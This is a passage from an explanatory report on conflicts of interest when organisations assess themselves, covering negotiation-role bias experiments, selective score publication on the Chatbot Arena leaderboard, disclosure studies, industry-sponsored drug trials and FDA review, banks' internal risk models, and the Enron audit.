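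The researchers' next experiment tested whether people could set a role aside when they had a reason to. They recruited 112 people, mostly young adults from around two universities in Pittsburgh, and put them in groups of four to negotiate the sale of a company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a valuation that the clients would never see. The researchers told the agents to be impartial and paid them an extra $3 if their valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of eight professors.

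The sellers' agents still gave an average estimate of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million, a gap of nearly $8 million. Both groups knew that their roles had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought the role had raised their estimate by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million.

Some agents received a fixed fee, some shared in their client's gains, and others could earn future business from the client. These different incentives made no significant difference to their private valuations. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received the same fixed fee, and some never met their clients. The gap was smaller but still large, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents were also overconfident. When they could bet on being within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation,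 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

Moore and colleagues think that after people argue for one side, those arguments come to mind more easily, and people tend to bring their beliefs into line with what they have said. In the earlier *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues called the gradual version of this "moral seduction", in which professionals don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

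If this is right, a company cannot solve the problem just by taking its testers off the bonus scheme, because people with no money at stake still favoured their own side. But the null result for pay is weak evidence that money doesn't matter. The study divided only 56 agents among three pay schemes and two roles. The sums were a few dollars, whereas an employee's shares could make her rich.

The experiments also used questions that left a lot of room for judgement. Counting how many programs run without errors leaves less room for bias than valuing a company, though the tester still chooses which programs to count. An AI company's safety team may also see its role as finding faults, and the same psychology could then bias its judgement against the product. That probably depends on whether the people it reports to are pleased when it finds a fault.

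### Publishing the best result

Companies also choose which results to publish. In medicine, favourable drug trials have been more likely to be published than unfavourable ones. A well-documented case in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a website that has ranked AI models by popular vote since 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry statistical model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

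Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data from about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 private versions on the main leaderboard, and Meta tested 27 shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

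Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each score depends partly on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked, so the highest score is likely to be a lucky one. When researchers submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, one scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two scores had overlapping margins of error and so differed only by ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes the best of many scores. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score roughly 20 points too high.

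The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and gave two figures that are hard to reconcile, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the spread of the simulated score distribution, which the researchers had picked arbitrarily, determined the result. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, makes the same objection. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new visitors voted.

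The operators seem to be right that the simulation is weak evidence of how large the gain is on the real site. They are also right that fresh votes correct for luck, since new votes will not repeat the chance results of the earlier ones. But the correction only helps if enough fresh votes arrive before people rely on the score, and a company gets much of its publicity in the first days after a launch.

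Fresh votes also don't remove the advantage of choosing between versions that really differ. When the researchers submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena sees this as a benefit because the site helps companies find their best model, which is fair if "best" means the one visitors like most. But it is less helpful to readers who use the ranking to judge a company's general ability, because a company with many private attempts can find a version that suits the site's voters, an option that a rival with one attempt doesn't have.

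The version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was not quite the same as the one released to the public. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Selecting models this way goes beyond unconscious bias, though each score may have been accurate for the version tested.

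LMArena first replied to the study that it published only the score of the model that a company released. Willison was disappointed, because the reply did not address the practice of testing dozens of versions and keeping the other scores secret. LMArena later promised that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. It denied having any secret or preferential policy, saying that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit private versions if there was capacity.

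The site, now called Arena, has since tightened some of its rules. Since April 2026, its policy has been that a company wanting an early score must confirm in writing that the tested model is the same as the one it plans to release, and Arena removes the model if it turns out to be different (Arena, 2026). But according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site still lets companies test several versions in private and shares each company's results only with that company. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on the number of private versions, for example three at a time.

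Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than rival models. The operators were defending their own product. Readers can account for these interests in this case because each side published enough detail for the other to check its arithmetic.

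Rankings can exaggerate the top model's ability even without private testing. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that if every model takes the same test once, the top model still probably owes part of its position to luck, because sorting the scores selects for luck as well as ability. So some of the exaggeration on any leaderboard is not caused by a conflict of interest.

There is also some evidence against widespread gaming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares benchmarks on which leading AI companies had published results with those on which they had not. If the companies had been tuning their models for the tests they report, or reporting only flattering ones, their models should look more capable on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is rough, since a benchmark counted as reported if a single leading company had published one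 result on it, but it suggests that any industry-wide effect is not enormous.

All of this concerns scores that companies want to be high. In a test for dangerous abilities, publishing the best of many attempts is right, because an attacker can also try many times and needs to succeed only once. The selective choice there would be to publish a typical attempt or the model's worst one.

### Disclosing the conflict

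A company could leave the test as it is and disclose its stake to readers. This works only if readers can estimate how much the conflict has distorted the advice and correct for it, and if the disclosure does not make the advice worse. Disclosure costs little and seems fair, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it.

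Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in an experiment they published in 2005. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes it in full. The participants were 147 students. Some estimated the value of the coins in six jars, seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Others acted as advisers, who examined each jar closely and sent the estimators a suggested value. All estimators earned more for accuracy. One group of advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and the rest earned more if the estimator guessed too high. Half the advice from this second group came with a prominent note about how the adviser was paid.

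| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Disclosure raised the advised values by another $4, and estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Their errors grew significantly, though the fall in their earnings narrowly missed statistical significance. Cain suggests that advisers who expect readers to discount their advice may exaggerate more to make up for it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which he calls moral licensing.

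One flaw in the experiment was that people tended to underestimate what was in the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth by accident. This is why hidden conflicts did so little damage, and why the group that received a warning was almost exactly right on average, even though its individual guesses were less accurate. The estimators also had very little information of their own to check the advice against.

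Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran another study, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. This time the estimators received a photograph, a map and details of each house, and kept the same adviser for four rounds. The advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Estimators who knew about a conflict now discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. Even so, Cain reports that disclosure affected people's earnings in much the same way as before. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later found further support for both exaggeration and moral licensing.

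Advisers outside a laboratory have reputations to lose, so markets might correct the problem. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to worry about their reputations. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is less reassuring for AI safety, because the people harmed by a dangerous model may not be customers who can take their business elsewhere.

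Some experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that many of those experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. They argue that bias in medicine is usually harder to see, and that disclosure is less likely to protect anyone there. This is a good point about honest bias, though Cain was defending his own earlier findings. The evidence so far shows that disclosure can backfire, but not how often it does outside the laboratory.

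The experiments are an imperfect guide to system cards, because everyone who reads a system card already knows that the developer has a stake in the model. Saying so would probably change little, for better or worse. Readers would learn more from details that let them correct for the bias themselves. For example, a developer could report that its model failed the first two runs, that the engineers suspected a bug each time, and that the model passed the third. A reader could then judge how much weight to give the pass.

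## What does medicine show about companies and hospitals that review themselves?

Drug companies usually design and pay for the trials of their own products, and often run them too. Governments allow this, within limits, largely because trials are expensive. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average and that industry funds about 70% of trials. *Cochrane in CORR®* (Devji and Busse, 2017) reports that industry funds six times as many trials as the US federal government, and that its contracts often restrict the independence of the academics who write up the results. A government that banned self-testing would have to pay for most drug research itself or go without it.

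### Do sponsored trials favour the sponsor?

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, gathered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. (Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence.) The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the finding was more common in sponsored studies.

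| Finding | Ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

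If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be of much use.

Sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments at random and followed them up about as well as other studies did, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who graded each study with a standard checklist would therefore have missed whatever was biasing the results. The sponsored studies' conclusions were also less likely to match their results, so some of the favourable tone came from how the results were written up.

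Sponsored drugs may do better in trials because they are better. The Institute of Medicine committee noted in 2009 that companies do not fund trials unless they see a reasonable likelihood of success. A company can also make success more likely by choosing a weak comparator (the treatment that the other patients in the trial receive). *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* looked at 157 trials that three leading journals published between 2018 and 2020. The industry-funded trials more often had positive results and more often compared the drug with a placebo or with nothing. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug.

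Trials between rival drugs are harder to explain this way. Lundh told UCSF, in *Industry funding changes study results research shows* (2012), that when a sponsored study compared two drugs, the winner was most often the sponsor's, even though two rival drugs cannot each be better than the other.

Oostrom compared trials of the same pair of drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its maker had sponsored the trial or had ties to its authors. The effect was 83% between trials with different industry funders, and 39% between industry-funded trials and trials without industry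 funding. A larger effect between industry funders makes sense because rival companies have opposite stakes, whereas a university may not care which drug wins.

Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose worse comparators. The reply is therefore partly right, and simple comparisons such as Cochrane's don't separate these choices from bias. But a large effect of funding remained among trials of the same drugs. It came mostly from the antidepressant trials, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to show a significant effect on their own. Funding might also be correlated with unrecorded differences between trials, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

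The differences Oostrom could measure, such as dose, trial length and patients' age, explained almost none of the effect. Unpublished trials seemed to explain much more. Including them would shrink the effect by between half and nine-tenths, depending on how many there were. These estimates rest on strong assumptions about trials nobody has seen, but they suggest that much of the bias arises after the trial is over.

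### What the regulator knew and doctors did not

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can go on sale, has a fuller record of drug trials than the medical journals. Companies must register with it every trial they intend to use to support an application, and must report the results even if they are unfavourable. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used this record to check the published research on 12 antidepressants. They found 74 trials with 12,564 patients in the FDA's files and looked for each trial in the journals.

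| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Among the published trials, 94% appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA's figure for all the trials was 51%. Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, which measure the gap between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores. An effect size of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The drugs' effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals exaggerated it by 32%. All 12 drugs still beat the placebo when the researchers combined each drug's trials.

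The study cannot show whether companies held back disappointing results or journals rejected them. Journals' preference for positive results could account for many of the 22 missing trials, though it is a less convincing explanation for why 11 others were presented as successes. Every trial had a company sponsor, so the study also cannot show whether universities behave better. The researchers counted a trial as unpublished if it appeared only in an article covering several trials. Turner had once worked as a medical reviewer for the FDA, and the study uses the FDA's judgments as its standard. The researchers did not claim that the methods agreed with the FDA were always the best.

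*Reporting bias in medical research* found examples of the same problem in 40 medical conditions. The problem seems to have become less severe. In an update to the antidepressant study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The published account matched the FDA's for 7 of the 15 trials that were not positive (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs, according to the update. The journals exaggerated the effect size by 0.05, half as much as before.

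Negative trials can still be left out of journals. The companies behind vilazodone, one of the four drugs, ran two trials with positive results and five with negative results, and only the positive ones appeared in journals.

### Safeguards during a trial

Medicine has added several safeguards to sponsored trials, and each deals with a different opportunity for bias.

Registration makes it harder to hide a whole trial. Since 2005, journals in the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have refused to publish new trials unless the investigators registered them before enrolling patients. Anybody who checks the registry can then see that a result is missing, so not reporting a bad result no longer hides it the way it does in Dye's model. This only works for registered trials, though. Turner and colleagues list a registry number for both of vilazodone's published trials and for none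 of the five unpublished ones.

A company can also publish a trial but change what counts as success. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking good on any one measure, and the trial records ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one looks good is about 40%. The company therefore has to name its main measure, or primary endpoint, before it sees the results. All 11 of the misreported trials in Turner's first study had failed on their primary endpoint. Nine of the published articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a better one. Naming the endpoint in advance lets outsiders detect a switch if they can see the original plan, but it does not prevent an article from describing a negative result misleadingly. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* found 15 antidepressant trials whose articles correctly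 reported a negative result, but five of those articles had abstracts that called the treatment effective.

Blinding protects a trial's measurements from bias. In a depression trial, a psychiatrist or psychologist usually scores the patients' symptoms, and may score them more generously if they know which patients took the new drug. Patients who know may also report feeling better. But blinding does not affect whom the company chooses to study. Oostrom gives the example of St John's wort, a herbal remedy that a 1996 analysis without company funding found effective for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found no benefit in major depression. Critics objected that even the herb's strongest supporters did not claim it worked for serious cases.

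During a long trial, somebody has to check that the drug is not hurting people. If the company did this itself, it would see the results early and could stop at a favourable moment. If it looked at the data five times, at equal intervals, and stopped as soon as the difference was statistically significant, the chance of a false positive would rise from 5% to about 14%. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians. The committee reviews interim results for each group, which the company does not see, and recommends whether to continue. It usually follows rules set in advance that require stronger evidence for stopping early.

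These committees are less independent than their name suggests. The sponsor normally appoints and pays the members, and it can reject their advice. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent, though companies often appoint one anyway. A committee also has no say over the choice of comparator or what the company publishes.

### The regulator's own analysis

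Companies that apply to the FDA must submit their raw data as well as their conclusions. The FDA's statisticians can repeat the analysis using the methods that the company specified beforehand. This guards against a company that drops patients with unfavourable results or tries several calculations and reports the best. It is a much stronger check than reading the company's paper, because the reviewers can see what the company would have preferred to omit. But the company still collected the data, and repeating the analysis cannot fix a trial that used the wrong dose or a weak comparator.

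The FDA can also refuse approval, and companies have to take its objections seriously because they cannot sell a drug in the United States without approval. This means the FDA decides whether a company's evidence is good enough. If the evidence leaves doubt about whether the drug works, the company may have to pay for another trial before it can sell the drug. A company that could approve its own drug would lack this incentive to produce better evidence.

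Regulators can still set a low standard for approval. The FDA approved vilazodone in 2011 after it succeeded in two of seven trials. Two successes are weaker evidence when a company has run seven trials than when it has run two. If a useless drug had a 2.5% chance of passing any one trial by luck, it would pass two out of two about once in 1,600 attempts, but at least two out of seven about once in 83. The approval may well have been right, because an effective drug can also fail trials, for example if they enrolled too few patients.

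The Hastings Center's *Conflict of Interest in Biomedical Research and Clinical Practice* describes the diabetes drug Rezulin, which the FDA approved on a fast track in 1997. It came off the market three years later, after causing liver failure in at least 90 patients. More than half of the scientists who tested it had received funding or other compensation from its maker. This does not prove that the payments hid the danger, since rare harms often appear only when many more people take a drug.

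The FDA's review also did little for doctors who relied on journals, because a regulator can stop a company from misleading the regulator and still leave it free to mislead everyone else. The agency knew which antidepressant trials had failed, but Turner's team had to get the reviews of eight older drugs from colleagues who had used the Freedom of Information Act.

### Do companies follow the rules?

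A 2007 US law was meant to close this gap by requiring the sponsors of many trials to post their results publicly, generally within a year of collecting the main data. Oostrom cites a 2020 investigation in which Piller reported that compliance was below 50% and that the government had never fined anyone. Oostrom also checked 163 antidepressant trials that sponsors had registered between 2006 and 2010. Only 23% had results in a data set that ran to 2015 and drew on journals, registries, regulators and the companies. Estimates vary a lot, and some of the missing trials may have ended early or taken longer than expected.

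Even imperfect rules seem to have helped. In Oostrom's data, the advantage of sponsored drugs was significantly smaller after journals began to require trial registration in 2005. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though that evidence was weaker. Registration may not explain the whole decline, because other things changed over the same period, including the 2007 law and a growing expectation that companies would share their results. The timing fits the view that hidden trials caused much of the problem.

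### Review boards inside hospitals

An institutional review board must usually approve a US trial before it can enrol patients. The board decides whether the risks are reasonable and whether the consent form explains them. Many boards belong to the hospital or university that wants to do the research. That institution may gain money and prestige from a study its own board could stop, as in the Gelsinger case.

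Federal rules require a board to have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may not take part in approving it. This rule covers a member's own stake but not the interest that most members share as employees, and a single outsider can do little against pressure from a dean like the one in Resnik's example.

Institutions also judge whether their researchers' financial interests are serious enough to report. According to the Hastings Center, the Association of American Medical Colleges found that researchers had disclosed many more interests since the rules became stricter in 2011, but that institutions had not reported more of them to NIH. The association, which represents the institutions, says this suggests that the rules add cost without much benefit. It could equally mean that institutions are lenient with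 their own staff.

Many trials have since moved to a board outside the hospital, mainly for efficiency. A trial at 30 hospitals could need 30 boards to review the same plan, which led to delays and contradictory demands. In 2018 NIH began to require a single board for most multi-site studies that it funds, and other federal agencies adopted a similar rule in 2020. Review is now more independent for most of the hospitals in these studies, because they rely on a board that isn't their own. But if the board belongs to the hospital leading the study, that hospital still reviews its own research.

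The alternative is a commercial board, which reviews trials for a fee. It has no stake in the hospital's patents or reputation, and a dean cannot threaten its members' careers. The applicant pays the same fee whether the board approves or refuses the trial, but can take the next trial to a competitor. A board that often refuses trials or takes a long time may therefore lose customers.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, made up a medical device and sent a plan for testing it on people to three commercial review boards. One approved the plan and two rejected it, which shows that paid reviewers can miss glaring problems but can also turn down a customer. Three boards are too few to show how common the failure was, and GAO did not send the plan to hospital boards for comparison. There is still little evidence about which kind of board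 protects patients better, because regulators have no accepted way to measure this.

### Who pays the regulator?

The FDA depends on company money too. Since 1992 it has charged drug companies fees, which now cover roughly two-thirds of its spending on regulating human drugs. Companies pay for a review whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and they cannot take the application to a rival agency if they want to sell in the United States. In both respects the FDA is better protected from company pressure than a commercial review board. But the industry as a whole can still put pressure on it, because Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated with the industry over what the money will fund. Much of that negotiation concerns how quickly the agency reviews applications.

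Reviews did become faster, but researchers disagree about how much harm this did. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials replied that they could not reproduce this with the agency's own data. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee system had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Both studies mainly concern speed. Deadlines and extra staff arrived with the fees, so it is hard to tell whether dependence on company money by itself makes reviewers more lenient.

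Besides fees, industry money can also reach a regulator through its outside advisers. In 2005 a panel of outside experts advised the FDA that the painkillers Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx could be sold despite evidence that they raised the risk of heart attacks. The Hastings Center notes that 10 of the 32 panel members had recently consulted for the drugs' makers. The FDA could have kept those ten off the panel, but it has no such remedy for its dependence on fees.

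## What does finance show about self-assessment and paid auditors?

As in medicine, some companies in finance assess themselves, and some outside reviewers depend on industry money. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans and trades are, and these estimates help to determine how much capital the banks must hold. Supervisors check the estimates, and regulators can also limit how much a bank gains from them. A company's accounts are audited by a separate firm, but the company pays that firm, so the auditor needs protection from its client.

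### How banks help to set their own capital requirements

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose money. Governments set a minimum because a bank's failure hurts many people besides its owners. Shareholders often prefer to put in less, since borrowed money raises their returns in good years and the state may rescue the bank in bad ones.

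The capital a bank must hold for a loan is the amount lent, multiplied by a risk weight and then by 8%. Under Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, an ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so a loan of €100 needed €8 of capital. This rule was simple, but it let a bank lend to a riskier company at a higher interest rate without holding more capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, therefore let banks use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A formula turns that estimate into a risk weight. If the estimate is 0.38%, the weight is about 65% and a loan of €100 needs only €5.19 of capital.

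Supervisors approved each model before it could affect capital. A bank had to show that it had used the model for at least three years, check the model every year, and adjust it if the estimates didn't match actual defaults. But many banks each had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total, and the banks knew the borrowers much better than the supervisors did.

### Default estimates at German banks

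*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied loans by German banks from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 used their own models to set capital. These were the largest banks and held about half the loans.

The banks switched to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved their models. In the meantime, they also had to report default estimates for loans still under the old system, where the estimates did not affect capital requirements. Two banks could therefore lend to the same company in the same year and both estimate its probability of default, when only one of them would gain from a low estimate. Behn and colleagues found that estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they counted towards capital requirements. If the typical estimate of 0.38% was too low by that much, a bank should have held between €5.85 and €6.09 of capital against a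 €100 loan instead of €5.19.

The researchers also compared the estimates with what happened later. The table divides the loans under the new system into four equal groups by the bank's own estimate. The capital figures are for €100 of lending without collateral.

| Bank's estimate of default | Actual defaults, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital based on the estimate | Capital based on actual defaults |
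|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Banks underestimated default rates most for the loans that looked safest. They had the most to gain on these loans, because under the capital formula a small cut in a low estimate greatly reduces the required capital. Accidental errors would produce some of this pattern, since the lowest estimates are likely to include many that are low by accident. But accidental errors should also make the highest estimates too high, and those were slightly too low as well. Using actual default rates would have raised the required capital on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

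The recession between 2008 and 2012 does not explain the difference between the two systems, although defaults in a recession might exceed any reasonable forecast. The same banks' estimates for loans under the old system were close to the actual default rate in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. Supervisors had also approved the better models first, which should have made the estimates under the new system more accurate.

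It is less clear how deliberate this was. Banks charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under the new system and 7.9% on the others, which the researchers took as a sign that banks knew the first group was riskier. However, the researchers had to work out these rates from repayment records, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers after the switch, and the errors in these estimates were larger for loans made after it than for loans made just before. One possible explanation is that loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions of a borrower when doing so would require the bank to hold more capital.

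Behn and colleagues say their study is not about outright fraud and compare the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. Incentives still affected the banks' estimates. Banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates for the same company in the same year, and the mismatch between required capital and actual losses was greater when the rules let a bank estimate more of the formula's inputs itself.

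### Trading losses

Loans can take years to go bad, but a bank knows its trading losses every day. It reports a "value at risk" for its trading, which here means the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with accurate estimates should average about 0.63 breaches (days with losses above that level) per quarter.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) covers 497 quarterly reports by large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks' models were too cautious in calm years and much too optimistic during the financial crisis, with an average of 0.09 breaches per quarter in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009. The average for the whole period was 0.54, which looks accurate only because these errors offset each other.

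An honest modeller could also have failed to foresee the crisis, so the researchers controlled for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all banks in the same quarter. A bank whose equity capital fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the average. A low risk estimate is most valuable to a bank when it is short of capital, because capital is then harder to raise.

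Regulators penalise banks for underestimating risk, but the penalty may be too weak. A bank must hold capital equal to three times its reported ten-day value at risk. This multiplier rises if the bank has more than four breaches in a year (days when its loss exceeds its daily estimate), and reaches four at ten breaches. If a bank's daily results follow a bell curve and it reports 10% less risk than it has, it would expect about 4.5 breaches a year, so it would have a roughly even chance of avoiding any penalty. If it reported 25% less, it would expect about ten breaches. Even the highest multiplier would then only bring its capital back to the level required under honest reporting, since four times 75 equals three times 100, and it would do so only after a delay. The supervisor could also make the bank fix its model.

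Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the first penalty threshold. Those just above it had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as those just below it. Banks below the threshold had a strong reason to stay there, while banks above it were already under closer scrutiny and had less to lose. Bad models probably don't explain so large a difference. They would tend to cause breaches in both periods, but a model is unlikely to be much worse at five breaches than at four. The evidence is still indirect, since nobody observed a bank deciding to understate its risk. A bank could understate its risk through technical choices, such as how much past data to use. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with low equity capital chose less conservative methods.

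### A floor under the banks' own estimates

Regulators responded by limiting how much a bank can gain from its models. Under the final version of Basel III, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed in 2017, a bank's total requirement cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would produce. If the standard method requires €8 for every €100 lent, the floor is €5.80. For a bank that held only loans from the safest-looking group in the German study, the floor would raise the requirement from €1.90 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied.

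The floor's main advantage is that it works even if supervisors cannot find the error in a model. But a bank whose models put it above the floor can still gain by understating its risk, and a bank with truly safe loans must hold more capital than it needs. This gives the safe bank some reason to make riskier loans, which is the problem the models were supposed to solve. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* gives an older estimate that the floor would affect about a quarter of banks by 2028, so most would still be above it.

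The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the floor was in effect in about 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions. The European Union has been phasing it in since January 2025. Britain postponed its own rules to 1 January 2027, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*.

The United States included the 72.5% floor in its 2023 proposal but dropped it in the March 2026 version, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). The new proposal would stop banks from using their own models for credit risk, so there would be nothing for a floor to limit. It would still allow models for trading risk, and it rejects the floor there too, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. The proposal is therefore stricter than the international standard on loans and more lenient on trading, where Begley and colleagues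 found underreporting. The rules were still pending on 1 December 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*).

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron used a network of partnerships to hide debt and inflate its profits, even though it had an outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

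Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. The fees Enron paid Andersen show a motive but do not prove this. There is also some evidence that Enron put pressure on Andersen. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen whom the audit team had to consult, objected to Enron's accounting for some of its partnerships. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off its work for Enron.

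Even a firm that only does audits loses its fee if the client leaves. Andersen would have earned $25 million a year from Enron without the consulting work that people often blame for its conflict of interest.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, mainly in response to Enron and a larger accounting fraud at the telephone company WorldCom. The act dealt with several threats to auditors' independence that accountants recognise, such as self-review and familiarity.

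| Change | Problem it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors may not sell their audit clients services such as bookkeeping, valuation or the design of accounting systems | Auditors reviewed their own firm's work and depended on consulting income | The audit fee, and tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it |
| The partner in charge must leave the audit after five years | Partners grew close to the client's managers | The same firm can keep the client indefinitely |
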